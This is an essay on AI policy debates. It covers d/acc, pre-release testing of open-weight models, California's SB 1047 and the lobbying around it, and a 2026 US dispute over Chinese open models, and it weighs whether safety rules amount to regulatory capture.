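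In practice, d/acc means choosing which technologies to speed up. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese translation of a progress report on d/acc, Buterin (2025) favoured technologies that help people defend themselves rather than do harm, and that spread power rather than concentrate it. His examples, none of which requires a ban, included open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and Community Notes, the system on X in which users attach corrections to misleading posts.

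An open AI model is harder to classify under Buterin's d/acc because it spreads power but may also help attackers. His two tests can therefore conflict, and d/acc alone is not enough to decide whether a developer should release the weights.

Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026 on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), an episode of the a16z crypto show, a podcast from Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm. They spent about eighteen minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that runs locally, then about eight on whether AI should slow down. The hosts summed up the dispute as whether anyone can steer acceleration at all.

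Verdon and Buterin have similar published views on open models and hardware. Verdon wants people to own the models and chips they rely on, and Buterin wants to spread power, which fits with that aim. They disagree about slowing down. Verdon told Fridman that he did not think "stagnation or slowing down is actually an option", because in his view a civilisation must grow or die.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin suggested that if liability rules proved too weak, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all of these chips or none, so that nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running.

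This design partly addresses the accelerationists' fear of favouritism, but it still depends on a few bodies at the top, which is the weakness Jezos and bayeslord warned about. Buterin accepts that risk to have an emergency brake. Verdon, who fears concentrated power more, thinks the brake is not worth the risk.

### Testing before release

A less drastic proposal is to test models before release. Amodei set out this position for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not protect anyone from terrorists or hackers, because terrorists and hackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

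He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, whether or not it published the weights. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Anthropic (2026) had proposed similar duties in June, along with outside evaluators and continuing disclosure of risks and incidents.

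Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to ban not open-weight models but "everything that makes them good". He thought its complaint about distillation was hypocritical, since Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing and had paid a large settlement over pirated books. Distillation is also one way followers catch up, so a successful crackdown would probably widen the gap that Verdon wants to keep narrow.

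Another worry is that open developers could not comply with testing requirements. Forkast described the plan as "high-barrier compliance" that favours established companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the position was defensible in principle, but added a caveat about well-funded companies. The concern about cost is easier to answer, because Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. A firm that can afford to train a leading model can also usually afford to test it.

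Deciding what counts as passing is harder. A closed lab whose model has a dangerous ability can cite its control over users as a safeguard. An open developer loses that control after release, so a serious test has to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. A rule that applied equally to both could then allow a closed model and forbid an open one with the same abilities. The rule would in effect cap the capability of open models, and because they trail closed models by only months, they would reach the cap soon after the closed labs did.

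Such a test is at least possible. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the company published the weights. Amodei also pointed to research on modular training, which might let developers keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that they can leave out of a release. If that works, the ceiling would limit only particular abilities, and the rest of the model could keep improving.

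Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thought this possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them. Without such an agreement, a testing law would hold back American open developers while anyone could still download untested weights from abroad.

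## Was it regulatory capture? SB 1047 in 2024 and the open-weights dispute of 2026

If AI safety laws are regulatory capture, the leading closed labs should support them and open developers should bear most of the burden. Neither would prove capture, since a lab may support a law because it believes in it, and a law may weigh more on open developers because nobody can recall published weights. But it is hard to call a law the leading labs' creation if most of them try to stop it. California's SB 1047 allows a fairly clean test, because legislators had to write down what they wanted and companies had to take sides. The American dispute over open weights in 2026 is messier, partly because Verdon himself proposed a measure that would have protected the closed labs.

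### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The 10^26 figure was also the general threshold in Biden's executive order. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

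A developer had to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a poorly supervised AI; or something equally grave. The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. Courts already use the reasonable care standard in negligence cases, where they ask what a sensible person would have done and do not expect perfect safety.

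The developer had to publish a safety plan, test the model before release, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. It also had to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model that it controlled. This rule did not cover copies on other people's computers.

The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could also award damages or order the developer to stop.

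The bill did not create a licence, as Altman had proposed to the Senate, although one version came close. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis that favoured the bill, set out amendments that would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor to release any covered model from 2028. The same version would have made developers that sold access to covered models publish uniform prices, and banned anticompetitive discrimination between customers. Legislators had dropped both rules by the end of August. They kept a nine-member board to approve changes to the thresholds, with one seat for the open-source community, and barred its members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

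### Andreessen Horowitz's two claims

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the opposition. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". He expected large companies to use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions, while start-ups and open-source researchers struggled to comply. On 19 June, he said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes.

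This was false. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the 5 June version then before the Assembly, required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Before that amendment, developers had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which is closer to Midha's wording but still falls short of proof.

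The June version absurdly let a developer escape most of the duties by giving this assurance before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the Assembly committee agreed that it was confusing and removed the exemption. Even before that change, though, a developer that could not give the assurance could train its model if it followed the safety rules.

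By August a16z was making a more careful argument. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, quoted the clause about certainty in a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and complained that nothing else in the bill explained what "reasonable assurance" meant. The final text replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard more familiar to courts.

The second claim was that the shutdown rule would end open-source AI. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, attributes it to Andreessen Horowitz, but neither Midha nor Ramaswamy put it that way. Midha thought legal risk would crush open-source research, and Ramaswamy argued that the shutdown rule covered models outside the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose company Andreessen Horowitz had invested in, did write that the "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community.

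The claim was wrong. The 5 June text already exempted copies that people had received under an open licence, though in language that few readers could follow. A rewrite later that month was clearer about modified copies, but it required developers to be able to stop "a covered model" without limiting this to models they controlled, so Ramaswamy's reading had some basis in the wording. The final text added that limit.

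In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied on 1 July that he had never meant the shutdown rule to apply to models that had left a developer's possession. He pointed out that people harmed by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer under ordinary law, whereas his bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. The large labs had already promised the White House that they would do this kind of safety testing. He also complained that neither firm had offered a realistic alternative.

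Ramaswamy answered that several start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models. The bill would not necessarily have covered them, because its threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not a company's total funding. His stronger objections were that the fine-tuning threshold had no minimum cost and that officers had to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury. The campaign against the bill spread false claims, but it also helped improve the text. The legislature added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and removed the perjury provision.

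### Responsibility for other people's changes

The better objection is that a company remained responsible for an open model after publishing its weights, because someone who fine-tuned the model below the threshold did not become its developer. The company's tests had to allow for people removing the safeguards, and it had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not enable a catastrophe.

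The Assembly committee doubted that this was possible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 65 million of the original training data. Yet the original developer would be responsible for changes made with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee's solution was to let regulators adjust the threshold later, which might have narrowed the problem but would not have removed it.

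Read literally, the bill's final text counted a copy fine-tuned below the threshold as modified only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the cheap modifications that are easiest to make. But the bill still required testing for such modifications, so it is also unclear how a court would have treated them.

None of this made a developer automatically liable for whatever strangers did. If it had removed the safeguards from its own model, tested the result thoroughly and found no serious danger, it would have had a good defence. The bill also excluded harms that releasing the model had not materially enabled. Still, a closed lab could reduce its legal risk by refusing to let customers fine-tune its model, an option an open developer did not have. SB 1047 therefore fits one of the capture charge's two predictions. Safety critics would reply that open developers faced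 a heavier burden because open release was more dangerous.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, warned that developers would copy one another's safety practices because that would be the safest legal course. The final text supports his warning, since it would have had courts consider whether a developer's safety plan was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models. The leading labs' practices could therefore have become the legal standard without any lobbying. Such copying would also have reduced the variety that Jezos and bayeslord think progress depends on.

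### Who took which side

Verdon played a small part in the campaign. He and Extropic's chief technology officer, Trevor McCourt, signed the *Open Letter* of September 2024 that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In a message beside his signature, Verdon wrote that the bill would hurt "primarily small startups who would be paralyzed by the regulatory ambiguity". He did not mention capture there, though others did. Shivani Mitra, who signed as chief executive of the open-model developer Nous Research, called the bill an attempt at capture "by powerful monopolies".

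The letter's central sentence warned that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Fortune (2024) had quoted the same phrases in July from an open letter by Andreessen Horowitz, so the firm seems to have supplied the wording. It was far from alone in opposing the bill, since the later letter's 228 signatories included Yann LeCun and professors at Berkeley and Stanford.

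Brian Chau ran a more sustained campaign. He led Alliance for the Future, a Washington non-profit whose *About Us* page described its purpose as opposing "the escalating panic around AI". That description does not use the e/acc label, so it is safer to count Chau as an ally. In his newsletter, From the New World, he argued that the bill would entrench large companies and that its rule on derivative models singled out open source. He said a developer could be liable if its AI wrote an innocent email and a criminal then added a link to malware.

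The final text dealt with that example by excluding harm from a model combined with other software unless the model had materially contributed, and by applying only to disasters. After the August amendments, Chau conceded in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", especially on criminal liability. He still claimed that it would fine open-source researchers enough to bankrupt any individual or small company. This ignored the $100 million threshold, which few individuals will reach.

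Most of the companies that stood to gain from SB 1047, if it was regulatory capture, opposed it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes long letters to lawmakers from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Meta's opposition is weak evidence against capture, since it released open weights and had the most to lose from liability for other people's changes. Google's is stronger because its best models were closed. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) notes that OpenAI also opposed the bill. Altman had asked the Senate to require licences only fifteen months earlier.

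OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. Someone who considers SB 1047 regulatory capture could reply that the company was holding out for a law it could shape more easily. That is possible, but the bill would then have been an obstacle to capture rather than an example of it.

Anthropic was the exception among the leading closed labs. In July it asked for extensive amendments, and in August, after the legislature had made many of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported the bill. According to Lovely, more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported it, which put many of them at odds with their employers.

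The safety movement was the main force behind the bill. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which drafted the bill "in all but name", according to Pirate Wires' hostile account, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Supporters give a similar but friendlier account. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces part of the bill's origin to a conversation in which an acquaintance of the blog's author explained AI risk to a state senator. In Andreessen's terms, SB 1047 had many Baptists (sincere believers in regulation), but most of the supposed bootleggers (companies that stood to profit from it) lobbied against it.

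Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) began by praising the state's AI industry, which he said included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He mainly argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a "false sense of security" because it would not cover smaller, specialised ones (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting.

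The accelerationists had feared that SB 1047 would reach small developers, but Newsom vetoed it partly because it left out small models. An AI hacker house still held an "SB 1047 Veto Party" (Zeff, 2025, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

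### Chinese open weights and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic, a closed lab, was the first company to suffer from federal intervention in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July after the department relented. This does not fit the picture of a cartel between the government and the leading labs, but it is consistent with Verdon's broader warning about concentrated power, because officials could decide which models a company could sell. Officials could later use that discretion to favour companies on good terms with the administration.

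Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, came close to the best American models and was much cheaper. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) compares the prices of about 750,000 words of output:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | Anthropic | Closed | $50.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open | $15.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | Open | $4.40 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open | $0.87 |

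American companies were already using Chinese models for some of their work and keeping more expensive models for the hardest parts. Constantin (2026), in *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*, thought this threatened OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations as they prepared to go public. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expected the leading labs to be fine, but wanted the United States to make open alternatives possible. Whoever was right, closed labs now had a much stronger commercial reason to want restrictions on open models than in 2024.

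Officials in Washington were discussing such restrictions. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, spoke of the regulatory risk around open models, then insisted that he was predicting regulation, not recommending it. This matters for the charge of regulatory capture because forecasting regulation is not lobbying for it. But a company that expects a ban because of such a forecast may avoid Chinese models in advance, and the closed labs would then gain customers without any new law.

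On 18 July Verdon proposed a tariff on Chinese models, charged on every token a company served commercially. In an aggregator's copy of the proposal, he acknowledged that the tariff would protect the profit margins of closed American labs, and said it would also help American open models.

The effect would depend on the rate. A hypothetical tariff of $10 on the amount of output in the table would raise the price of Kimi K3 from $15 to $25, still half the price of Fable. It would raise DeepSeek's V4-Pro from $0.87 to $10.87, more than twelve times its old price. Because a flat charge per token raises the prices of the cheapest models by the largest percentage, American open models, which compete with them on price, might gain more than Anthropic or OpenAI. People who ran a downloaded model for themselves would presumably pay no tariff, because nobody would be selling them the service.

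The proposal is still awkward for Verdon. A tariff would raise prices for the start-ups he says he wants to protect, and officials would have to decide which models count as Chinese, including whether American models built on Chinese weights do. It would use state power to shield domestic companies from cheaper competitors, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board shielded the airlines. Verdon could reply that a tariff leaves the weights free to download and that a world dependent on Chinese developers would not be decentralised either. But this is an argument for a particular balance of power, and it is hard to reconcile with a separation of AI and state.

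Other companies defended open weights more simply. A group of start-ups published a letter on 22 July, and Nvidia, Microsoft and others followed with one on 24 July. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Amodei published his own statement on 27 July.

The signatures are modest evidence. Nvidia and Microsoft had commercial reasons to sign, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Microsoft rents them computing power. OpenAI and Google gave up little by joining a letter that other large companies had already published, and it did not commit them to releasing their best models. Even so, two leading closed labs publicly opposed the kind of restriction that would have helped them most.

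### Where policy stands, and how the charge fares

By December 2026 the federal government had not imposed a general ban on open weights or on Chinese models. The Record reported in November that the Republican chairs of two House committees wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for giving officials early access to leading models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *Lawfare* argued in October that the government was running a licensing system in practice. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

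The positions of four large companies in the two disputes show how uneven the support for the capture charge is:

| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | Open-weights letters of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed later |
| Google | Opposed | Signed later |
| Microsoft | Opposed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Qualified support | Did not sign |

Only Anthropic's behaviour roughly fits the charge of regulatory capture. Its motives are hard to separate, because the rules it favours match both its stated fears and its interests. Its belief in regulation seems sincere, since it supported SB 1047 before cheap Chinese models threatened its sales and accepted duties that would have applied to its own models. But its demand for action against distillation came after that threat appeared, and would protect its business more directly.

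The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing as a warning about how rules work than as an account of who wanted them. SB 1047 would have exposed open developers to risks that closed labs could avoid, even though OpenAI and Google opposed it. The unwritten system of 2026 may be more open to capture, because companies negotiate privately with officials, without the published thresholds or the board with conflict-of-interest rules that SB 1047 included. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whom the framework favours.
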